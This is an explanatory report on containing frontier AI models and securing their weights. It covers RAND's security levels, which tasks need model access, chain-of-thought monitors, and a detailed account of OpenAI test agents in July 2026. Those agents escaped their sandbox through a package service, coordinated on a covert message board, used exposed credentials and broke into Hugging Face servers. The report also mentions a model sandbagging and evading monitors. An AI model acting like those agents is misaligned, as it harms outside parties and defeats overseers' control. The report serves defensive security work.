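# Containment and security work that does not require frontier model access

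## What containment is and what frontier model access means

Containment means keeping an AI system inside the computers and permissions its operator chose. It includes preventing anyone from copying the model's files out of the network that holds them, and keeping the model's actions within limits the operator has set. Containment overlaps heavily with ordinary information security, which protects the same files from outsiders and disloyal employees. Both use tools such as isolated networks, locked server rooms, restricted accounts, and logs. Engineers can build and test many of these tools without access to the model they protect.

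Containment and security matter most for frontier models and for the frontier labs that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of capability at a given time.

### Weights, servers and agents

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model's output is useful. They are stored as ordinary files, and anyone who copies the files has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, explains why these files deserve more protection than almost anything else a lab owns. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. A thief could therefore run the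 model without paying to train it. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure that the numbers fit into, but RAND thought an attacker might infer that from the weights.

Theft can also remove the lab's safeguards. Developers train many of a model's refusals into its weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that a thief could strip them out and redistribute an unrestricted version. The lab also can't monitor people who use the stolen copy, since it runs on someone else's machines. None of this applies to open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and securing one copy wouldn't keep the model from anyone.

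A lab loads a closed model's weights into specialised chips in a datacenter and runs the model there, a process called inference. Customers send text to those servers through an application programming interface (API) and receive text back, while the weights stay on the servers. RAND distinguishes five settings in which a lab has to protect the weights: training, research, the lab's internal use, the public API, and installations where another organisation runs the model on its own premises. However, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry effort on the highest level of AI security, said in a talk that labs sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*).

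An agent is a model that a program has connected to tools. The model writes a command, the program runs it on a computer and returns the result as text, and the cycle repeats until the task is done or someone stops it. The commands usually run on a different computer from the server that holds the weights. Operators often make that computer a sandbox, a restricted environment for untrusted code. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) would make this separation a design rule. The weights would sit in an innermost isolated zone, the Weight Enclave, and experiments that AI models conduct would run in confined environments elsewhere on the network.

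### Three failures

The oldest failure that containment has to prevent is theft, in which an outsider or an employee copies the weights and takes them away. The lab cannot recall the stolen copy or switch it off. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

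A model might also copy itself out of the lab. It would have to reach its own weight files, or get a person or another program to reach them, then move a very large amount of data past the lab's defences and find hardware to run on. Thiergart and Tzfati's group classes such a model as a distinct form of insider threat. The defences against it overlap substantially with those against hostile states, and the first version of the standard contains no measures aimed specifically at a misaligned model, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended. That is reasonable for some controls, such as a hard limit on outgoing data, which slows a spy and a model equally. Thiergart thinks that no system can contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, and that strong containment gives people time to find something better.

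In the remaining case, an agent acts outside its sandbox while its weights stay where they are. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026 when they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for hosting and sharing AI models. An agent can do a great deal of damage with a few kilobytes of commands, so a limit on outgoing data that would hinder someone stealing terabytes of weights may hardly slow it down. The lab still runs the model, though, and can stop it if somebody notices in time.

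Exfiltration means moving weights or other secrets out of the network that holds them, whoever does it. Escape means a model or agent acting outside the environment that confined it, with or without its weights. A model that copies itself out of the network and keeps running has done both.

Unauthorised use and the loss of algorithmic secrets are easy to confuse with these. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case of unauthorised use. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic that several people working for its data-labelling suppliers had obtained an API key through a security flaw and used it to run models their assignments did not cover, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The article reports that the route stayed open for several weeks but that nobody took any weights. Algorithmic secrets are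 techniques that make training cheaper or models better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone can reveal such a secret in a short conversation, so controls built around large files do little to protect it. The paper gives these secrets a separate scale of protection.

### Kinds of access

Frontier model access means being able to query, fine-tune or inspect a frontier model, or hold its weights, beyond what any paying customer can do. An outside firm (a company or nonprofit that builds or tests security for a lab without being part of it) may have only some of these kinds of access.

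The baseline is the public API, which is open to anyone who pays and is enough for much of this work. A firm can connect a commercially available model to its sandbox and observe how it behaves. However, the model's safeguards may block legitimate security work. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's investigators found that Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models blocked their reverse engineering because the guardrails misclassified it as an attack, and they used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

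Some organisations can query a model that the public cannot use, or query it earlier or with fewer refusals. From April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to approved security partners, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, had roughly 50 partners. The US government asks labs to submit their most powerful models for assessment 30 days before release (Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*), under a framework that the presidential order of June 2 describes as voluntary. A security partner can learn what a new model can do to a defence, but does not see inside the model.

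Fine-tuning goes further because it lets the outsider change the model's behaviour by training it on chosen examples, though the lab usually keeps the model's files. Some fine-tuning is sold commercially, and RAND counts it as part of a public API deployment. In this report, fine-tuning counts as frontier model access only if the lab does not sell it.

Access to internals means reading the intermediate numbers a model computes, which interpretability researchers use to try to find out why it gave an answer. Thiergart and colleagues list this among the tasks that need direct access to the weights, along with training, inference and fine-tuning, and they would confine all of them to the Weight Enclave. The fullest access is a copy of the weights, which lets an outsider run every experiment but creates another place from which the weights could be stolen. Some of the experts RAND interviewed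 thought weights could not be secure unless labs cut the number of people with authorised access to the low tens; others thought this unnecessary or infeasible. An outside firm that asks for the weights in order to protect them has to answer the argument that fewer people should have access.

Knowledge of the lab's buildings and networks is separate from access to the model. A team testing whether an intruder could reach the weights needs network diagrams, the source code of the access-control system, the layout of the server rooms and the lab's permission to attack, but it may never need to query the model. RAND's benchmark for the third of its five security levels includes an elite external team of this sort, with access to design and code. Conversely, a researcher could study a model's internals without learning who can enter the datacenter.

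Public discussion tends to merge containment with frontier model access. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, called for independent evaluators to have access to AI developers' internal systems to assess the models' capabilities and their safety measures (Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). "Internal systems" could mean unreleased models, the servers and procedures around them, or both. Which meaning is intended determines whether such access would be useful to a firm that builds network hardware.

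### The five security levels

The usual standard for protecting weights comes from the RAND report, released on May 30, 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. They sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defined a security level to match each class. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the attacker definitions in full.

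| Level | Attacker it should stop | Approximate size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, including hobbyists and untargeted attacks | One person with limited professional skill, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but significant access |
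| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The levels are cumulative. SL1 requires little more than modern commercial products and sensible settings, such as multifactor authentication. At SL3 the lab has to assume that an attacker is already inside, and it restricts who can access the weights and what software they can use to do so. SL4 moves critical protections from software into hardware. SL5 keeps weights that are not in production use on a network with no outside connection. RAND describes a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that can "likely" thwart the attackers it is meant to stop, and a system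 at SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 RAND thought SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from the national security community.

Experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the top two levels. Their views on those ranged from the view that SL3 measures would suffice against everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND offered its lists of measures as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, not as a compliance regime. Fuller standards followed in 2026, with the preliminary SL5 draft from Thiergart and colleagues in March and RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which lists 262 controls, in August.

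Estimates of the labs' security levels are partly guesswork. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most labs were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3. In December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) explains that this rating means security is adequate against conventional cyberattacks but not against espionage by technically advanced states. Anthropic responded that defending against such states needs more investment and cooperation with government.

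RAND's study covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, so a high rating would leave one of the three failures largely unmeasured. A lab could meet most of the SL4 benchmark while its agents worked in a badly configured sandbox with a route to the internet.

### Who works on this from outside

Security startups are the most visible outside actors, and the chief executive of one, Irregular's Dan Lahav, co-authored the RAND report, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Cloud and chip companies own or design much of the equipment that the models run on, but they are not all clearly outsiders, since Google sells cloud computing, designs chips and owns a frontier lab. Defence contractors have experience building shielded rooms and separated networks for classified work, which the SL5 draft uses as its model for physical security.

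Nonprofits have done much of the drafting, including RAND and the SL5 Task Force, which produced the SL5 draft. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project of more than 50 participants from labs, datacenter operators, chip providers and the national security world. Such drafts build on catalogues from standards bodies. The most important of these bodies is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose list of security controls underlies both the SL3 and SL5 standards. NIST is itself adapting that list to AI systems, and by August 2026 it had also issued a draft on AI datacenter security, which the law firm Wiley summarises in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

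The work of these outsiders is central to preventing exfiltration and escape if labs could not contain their models adequately without it. It is peripheral if labs could do as well alone, or if only the lab can take the decisive steps, such as choosing who may access the weights.

The same documents support both answers. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerator chips that protect a model even when the host computer is compromised. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for part of that protection, and a lab that buys its chips cannot redesign them. Yet under RAND's SL5 benchmark, software and hardware could come only from the lab itself or from an extremely reliable source, and few young companies could meet that condition. Thiergart told an audience in 2025 that the labs' own security teams would eventually have to deploy much of this, and advised people outside the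 labs to build what those teams say they need. The answer may also depend on the type of failure. Encrypted chip memory makes weights harder to steal, but it does not stop an agent from misusing a network connection its operator left open.

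## How to tell whether a security task needs the model

An outside firm can often design and build a security control without frontier model access but then have no way to show that the control works. For this reason, it helps to judge separately whether each stage of a task needs the model. In design, engineers choose a mechanism and set its limits. They then build it, and someone tests it by trying to get past it. In operation, the lab or a contractor runs the control every day and adjusts it when the lab changes models.

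### The substitution test

At each stage a reviewer can ask whether the work would come out the same if something else took the frontier model's place. Three substitutes cover most cases:

- A file of random bytes, as large as the weights, will do when the model is only something to store, encrypt, move or steal.
- An open-weight model will do when some model has to run, for instance to call tools or to fill a log with realistic entries.
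- A human attacker will do when the model is the adversary and the tester wants to know whether a skilled opponent can get through.

A stage passes if at least one substitute would give a result the lab could rely on. If none would, the reviewer should note exactly what is missing. The missing piece may be only a number, such as the size of the weights, which the lab can disclose without giving anyone access to the model.

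A defense can pass a test that uses a substitute for the frontier model and still fail against the real one. Random bytes used in place of model weights do not compress, but a thief can shrink real weights by storing each number less precisely, and RAND notes that models still perform decently at 4 bits per weight. A sandbox that holds a weak open-weight model may not hold a stronger one. Human attackers used in place of a model work more slowly than it would and cannot run hundreds of copies of themselves.

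A stand-in can also be much larger than a file. Lisa Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 datacenters in coordination with frontier labs, according to her profile at MATS, a research training programme.

A security task can pass the test and still need the lab's own staff. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, a 2026 essay by a security practitioner at a software company, gives two technical reasons for keeping some specialists inside the labs. Interpretability research needs the model's internals and training checkpoints, and hardening the servers that train and run models needs skilled people inside the organisation that owns them. Only interpretability depends on the model itself. Engineers could use a random file in place of the weights for most of the server work, but they would still need accounts on the lab's machines. By the essay's guess, a few dozen people do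 fundamental work on securing this infrastructure full-time. The essay places agent sandboxing, access management and exfiltration monitoring mostly with the organisations that deploy models, which have no special access to the models.

### A cap on outbound bandwidth

The SL5 draft proposes putting hardware at the edge of the Weight Enclave to limit how fast data can leave. Copying the weights out would then take too long to be worth attempting, even if nobody noticed.

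To design the cap, engineers need the size of the weights, the volume of legitimate output and a judgement about how long a thief would wait. The lab can supply the first two as figures. Tests with an open-weight model doing similar jobs could help engineers estimate the volume of output and how much the lab would reduce it by removing intermediate reasoning before answers leave the enclave. However, the design works only if the weights are substantially larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, as Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge. If that changes, the lab needs other controls. RAND adds that rate limits may become untenable if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

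Building the device requires no model, because the device counts bytes without interpreting them. Testing it doesn't require one either. The draft calls for regular exfiltration tests, and a tester can put a random file inside the enclave and try to get it out. A random file is better than the real weights here, because nothing valuable is lost if the file gets out. Human attackers can look for a way around the cap, such as a forgotten maintenance port.

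Once running, the device treats all traffic alike. Staff have to revisit the limit when the lab loads a model of a different size or researchers need more output, and they again need figures from the lab to do so. Nearly all the work on the cap can therefore be done without access to the model, with one reservation about the assumption behind its design.

### A monitor that reads a model's reasoning

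Many frontier models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor, often another AI model, reads this text and flags signs of harmful intent. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, set out five conditions for this monitoring to work. The model must reason in text and must need to do so for complex tasks. The text must be readable and reflect the computation the model performed. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour and do better than a monitor that sees only the model's actions.

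Random bytes contain no reasoning and a human attacker does not produce a chain of thought, so only an open-weight model could serve as a substitute. Engineers can use one to decide what the monitor should flag and what should happen after an alarm, but not to learn whether a particular frontier model does its hard reasoning in text. Press reports suggested that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, has an architecture that allows more reasoning without writing it down, though Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

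The software that collects a model's reasoning, sends it to the monitor and pauses a suspicious session can be built without frontier model access, because it works the same way with any model that writes its reasoning out.

Testing a monitor requires access to the model it will watch, because the detection rate depends on both. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade. Even so, good results on Sol would not have justified the same confidence in Astra, although OpenAI made both models. Results on another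 developer's open-weight model would be even less reliable as a guide to Astra.

Checking whether the reasoning is faithful also requires experiments on the model. One type of test rewords the chain of thought while keeping its apparent meaning. If the model does worse at the task, the exact wording was carrying information that a reader would miss. Other tests alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changes as expected, or check whether the reasoning mentions a hint that demonstrably influenced the answer. Davies and Bearman recommend a suite of tests because no single one detects every form of unfaithful reasoning.

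Without the raw reasoning, outsiders also struggle to interpret the results a lab publishes. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI attributes the difference to better alignment, which may well be right, but a model whose reasoning is harder to read could also produce fewer flags. An outsider would need the raw reasoning to separate the two effects.

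Labs have reason to withhold that text, since competitors could train their own models on it and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. But for a pilot risk assessment, developers gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their internal models and raw chains of thought under agreed terms. This is full frontier model access, and Davies and Bearman want labs to extend it to other qualified third parties.

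Running the monitor also requires frontier model access, because the operator handles the raw reasoning from every session and has to repeat the tests for each new model. But an engineer can check the monitor's coverage without that access, by starting sessions with an open-weight agent from every entry point in the system and counting how many reach the monitor. Gaps in coverage are a real problem, and Davies and Bearman cite a red-teaming exercise that found some.

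Other tasks also have some parts that need the model and some that don't. The SL5 draft requires labs to hold all incoming data in a separate staging area and screen it for material meant to corrupt or manipulate their models. A contractor can build and test the staging area with any files. But whether a text would manipulate a model depends on the model, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detectors are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries.

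### Sorting RAND's 38 attack routes

RAND's list of methods for stealing model weights gives a rough idea of how much security work is conventional. A method counts as conventional here if it would work just as well for stealing any other valuable file from the same organisation.

| RAND category | Routes | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Attacking software that nobody has updated | Conventional |
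| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Guessing passwords | Conventional |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Planting a backdoor in an encryption product | Conventional |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights | Conventional |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Training an imitation on the model's answers | AI-specific |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Tapping a cable | Conventional |
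| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Armed break-in | Conventional |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromising a vendor | Conventional |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | Conventional |

This gives 33 conventional routes and 5 AI-specific ones, but three of the five are doubtful. RAND describes two of them as forms of conventional attack. It treats flaws in machine-learning software as a subset of running unauthorised code, and deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain as a variation on ordinary supply chain attacks. One of its examples is ShellTorch, a flaw that let attackers run their own code through a widely available program for serving models. The attack would have worked just as well if the server had stored random numbers instead of a model. Counting these two routes as conventional changes the totals to 35 and 3.

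The remaining doubtful case is prompt-triggered code execution, in which an attacker words a request so that the model runs harmful code. The attack requires a model, but an open-weight one is enough to develop and test many of the defences, such as restricting what the code can reach. If this route is reclassified too, the count is 36 and 2.

That leaves model extraction, which means working out a model's weights from its answers, and distillation, which means training a new model to imitate those answers. Both attacks require querying the target model, but not necessarily with privileged access. RAND cites researchers who recovered one component of the weights of several OpenAI models through ordinary API access.

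Some work on side-channel attacks may need the model, although RAND lists them among the conventional routes. RAND warns that AI chips may leak information about weights through their temperature, sound or power consumption. A tester could investigate much of this by using random numbers as the weights in a model with the same architecture.

By count, between 87 and 95 percent of the routes are conventional. A later proposal by Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, also leans toward conventional work. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* groups the work needed for SL5 under hardware, software, personnel, facilities and "cross-asset support".

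These percentages count routes and do not measure risk. Guessing a password and seizing a datacenter with soldiers each count as one route, although almost any attacker can try the first and very few could attempt the second. RAND judged eight of the routes likely to be feasible only for state-level attackers. A thief needs just one complete path to the weights. RAND warns that extra spending on one category does not make up for gaps in another, so even if a lab closed all 36 conventional routes, an attacker could still build a working imitation of its model through distillation.

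The danger of the AI-specific routes is also the hardest to estimate. Experts' views on model extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. The list, like the rest of RAND's study, leaves out agents that escape their sandboxes. RAND also deliberately omitted manipulative prompts that do not lead to code execution.

### Mechanism and required strength

The main objection to the substitution test is that a control can work the same way for every model and still need to be much stronger for some than for others. Suppose a locked-down virtual machine has an undiscovered flaw in its software. A mediocre coding agent probably won't escape, but a model with expert hacking skills might. An engineer who tests the virtual machine with a weak open-weight model can confirm that the mechanism works, but learns little about whether it is strong enough to contain a more capable model.

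OpenAI's preparations for Astra fit this description. Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability under OpenAI's own framework, meaning that, with suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. In response, OpenAI tightened isolation and encrypted checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), among other measures. Both techniques are old, but the model's capability determined how strictly OpenAI had to apply them.

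Security engineers face the same problem with human attackers. RAND points out that defending against an attacker with two zero-days (flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about) is very different from defending against one with fifty. Its benchmarks therefore call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

Thiergart and colleagues offer a partial reply. They judge that defences against misaligned models "substantially overlap" with those against hostile states. If they are right, an outside firm can design its controls to stop state attackers, and controls that succeed should also contain a model less capable than those attackers.

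The overlap is the drafters' judgement, not a test result, and is probably weaker for some controls than others. A spy has to get into the Weight Enclave, but a model already runs there and sends out work that staff expect to receive. The draft's personnel controls include background interviews, nondisclosure agreements and restrictions after employment, which have no obvious equivalent for a model. The first version has no measures specific to misaligned AI, but the drafters say later versions will probably address it more directly.

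The reply also describes a standard that labs have not yet met. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly at or slightly below SL3, so their current controls lack the margin that protection against states would provide, and each jump in capability could make those controls inadequate.

An outside firm often doesn't need frontier model access to learn how strong its product must be, because a lab can publish or share an assessment of what its model can do, as OpenAI did for Astra. Showing that the product is that strong is harder and may require tests with a model of similar ability. A lab buying a sandbox should therefore ask the vendor how capable the attacker was in its tests, as well as whether the product works with any model.

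## What failed when OpenAI's test agents reached Hugging Face in July 2026

OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Its agents still escaped during an evaluation of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face's production servers. The fullest account is the technical report OpenAI released on August 26. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, also spent six days at OpenAI reviewing what the agents did. Their review, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), did not cover OpenAI's investigation or repairs, so the account of what OpenAI's staff noticed, and when, comes from OpenAI.

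### The controls in place

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether an agent can find and exploit software flaws. Each run had its own container, a sandbox that shares an operating-system kernel with other programs on the machine. Separate network rules controlled what each container could reach, and none could connect directly to the internet.

The agents still had to install ordinary software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which ran on OpenAI's own servers. Some other research workloads could also reach web content through a centrally controlled cache. A security tool monitored the research network for suspicious activity.

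OpenAI had several other safeguards that it did not use in these evaluations. In its commercial products, it uses classifiers to block dangerous requests, a system prompt to tell the model to stay within bounds, and a second model to review risky actions. It left these off because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. It also used chain-of-thought monitors in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations.

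### Warning signs from May to July

On May 8, an agent in a training run could not open the online files its task required. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, the package service, and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, so agents that were supposed to work alone were using Artifactory as a message board. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through Artifactory. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.

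Also on May 26, agents in an unrelated workload reached the internet through the web cache. They found login tokens that Hugging Face users had publicly exposed and used them to create a repository on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence linking this to the July intrusion, but it was an early sign that agents could use the cache to write to other companies' sites as well as read from them.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, the monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network and raised an alert. Within a day of the compromise, responders had traced the scanning to the evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. The failure was in deciding how to respond, which only OpenAI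 could do, rather than in detecting or explaining the activity.

The agents kept working until their traffic caused an Artifactory outage late on July 4. On July 5 responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They then rebuilt it, blocked the route to administrator rights and removed the login that many workloads shared. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog on July 6 and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7.

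According to OpenAI, the leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Yet one team had seen it in use in late May, and responders had identified it on June 27. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response.

### The intrusion and who noticed it

Just after midnight UTC on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents regained internet access through another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. Later that day they restarted the message board by writing messages in folder names. By July 13, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, and METR counts about 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the discussion concerned tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent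 of the tasks mentioned on the board were among those 198.

On July 9 two agents, one after the other, broke out of their test sandbox and took full control of the virtual machine around it. When the second tried to reach the internet from there, OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. It then got out through Artifactory, which was an exception to those controls.

On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the other agents. Users had exposed these credentials too. Between July 11 and July 13, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, took full control of at least one, gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's own timeline, quoted in security expert Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content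 they accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to hacking benchmarks.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through a pattern across the security alerts that it sorts with language models. It cut off the agents' access on July 13, according to Dubach's analysis of the attack. It then largely reconstructed what had happened by having an open-weight model work through more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face did all this without access to the model responsible, which it still hadn't identified when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16.

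OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. The activity came from a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own servers, and nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later, by which time agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster.

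On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found in the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. The two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, thirteen days after the agents had regained internet access.

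### Why "no direct internet access" was not isolation

OpenAI (2026) noted in a July 28 update that the evaluation environment did not give the models direct internet access. But the agents could contact Artifactory, which had internet access so that it could download packages, and they made it send requests on their behalf. A rule that blocks connections from a container does not block requests that agents in the container send through another machine.

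A reviewer can look for such routes without access to any model. The reviewer lists every service the sandbox can contact, then everything those services can contact, and continues until the list stops growing. If the internet is on the list, the sandbox has a possible way out, and its isolation depends on every program along the route. To do this properly, the reviewer needs an accurate network diagram, as well as permission to probe the network, because diagrams tend to omit old connections.

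Artifactory was also a weak barrier between agents. METR understands that JFrog did not explicitly design it to keep users' activity separate, and even before agents tried to communicate, they could see packages that others had fetched. The boundary around the group of agents and the boundaries between them therefore both depended on one program that OpenAI had not written. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) points out that JFrog's release notes for a later version credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. Any outside product can bring flaws of this kind into a lab.

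### Why layers must fail independently

OpenAI concluded that each security objective needs several overlapping controls that do not depend on one another. Simple arithmetic shows how much this independence matters.

Suppose two layers of security each fail 1 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 1 percent of 1 percent of the time, or once in 10,000. Now suppose both layers rely on the same part, which fails 0.5 percent of the time and takes both layers down when it does. Each layer still fails 1 percent of the time overall, so testing each one separately would give the same results as before. But the two now fail together at least once in 200, which is at least fifty times as often.

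| Arrangement | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| One layer | 1% (1 in 100) |
| Two independent layers | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| Two layers that share a part | 0.5% (1 in 200) |
| Three layers that share the same part | 0.5% (1 in 200) |
| Two layers that share a part, plus a third that does not use it | 0.005% (1 in 20,000) |

A third layer adds almost no protection if it relies on the same part as the first two. Money spent strengthening individual layers is also largely wasted until someone removes the shared part or adds a layer that works without it.

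The calculation treats failures as random, so it understates the risk. Attackers look for the shared part, and they can try many times. If 700 agents each made one separate attempt, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 7 percent against two independent layers and about 97 percent against two layers with the shared part. In July the agents' attempts were not separate, because they told each other what worked.

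Artifactory was the shared part in this case. The monitoring also depended partly on the systems it watched. On July 19, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. An intruder with those credentials might be able to interfere with the monitoring.

### The repairs

OpenAI made some of its repairs within a day of linking the two incidents and announced others in August. The repairs fall fairly clearly into two groups, those that depend on the model and those that don't.

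| Repair | Type | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Running all code from research workloads in microVMs | Model-agnostic | Each job has its own operating-system kernel |
| Denying outbound traffic by default | Model-agnostic | Workloads reach only destinations that OpenAI has approved |
| Isolating the network at two independent layers | Model-agnostic | The sandbox and the wider cluster each enforce their own limits |
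| Removing Artifactory from the research environment | Model-agnostic | The shared route out no longer exists |
| Monitoring the models' reasoning and actions | Model-dependent | Staff learn of an escape while it is under way |
| Alignment training | Model-dependent | Agents become less likely to attempt an escape |

An outside firm could have designed and built all the model-agnostic repairs, because they use established techniques and would work the same way whichever model was inside. The repairs still disrupted OpenAI's work considerably. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In mid-August, OpenAI still had to move a significant number of workloads to upgraded environments.

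Part of the monitoring system reads the model's internal activity at every token it produces. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing used by the activity it monitors. Responders are supposed to pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would have been early enough to prevent the intrusion. But this was an easy test, because the incident was already known and OpenAI had used what it learned from it to improve its monitors.

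The alignment work addresses what the agents did when they got stuck. OpenAI is training models to report a broken task or stop safely, to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents, and to stay within their original permissions when they find exposed credentials. An outside firm could not do this training without frontier model access.

OpenAI also measured how much its commercial setup would have helped, using a new evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. The rate can fall more than 100-fold when the model runs with the ChatGPT system prompt and harness, the program that connects a model to its tools. That is a very large effect for an easy measure, but the figure describes a favourable case, and OpenAI calls a similar result with the harness for Codex, its coding product, preliminary. If a reduction of that size had applied to the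 700 agents in the attack, about seven would still have taken part, and a single agent was enough to find and share the 14 credentials. As with monitors, the lab has to repeat the measurement for each new model.

Another repair depends more on the lab's management than on technology. OpenAI is writing rules on when staff must escalate a warning, who must respond and who may stop a run. These rules directly address the June 27 decision.

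OpenAI's repairs removed one shared service that could reach the public internet but missed another, the training environment's Domain Name System (DNS) server, which looks up internet addresses. On September 20, an agent in a training run discovered this route and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports.

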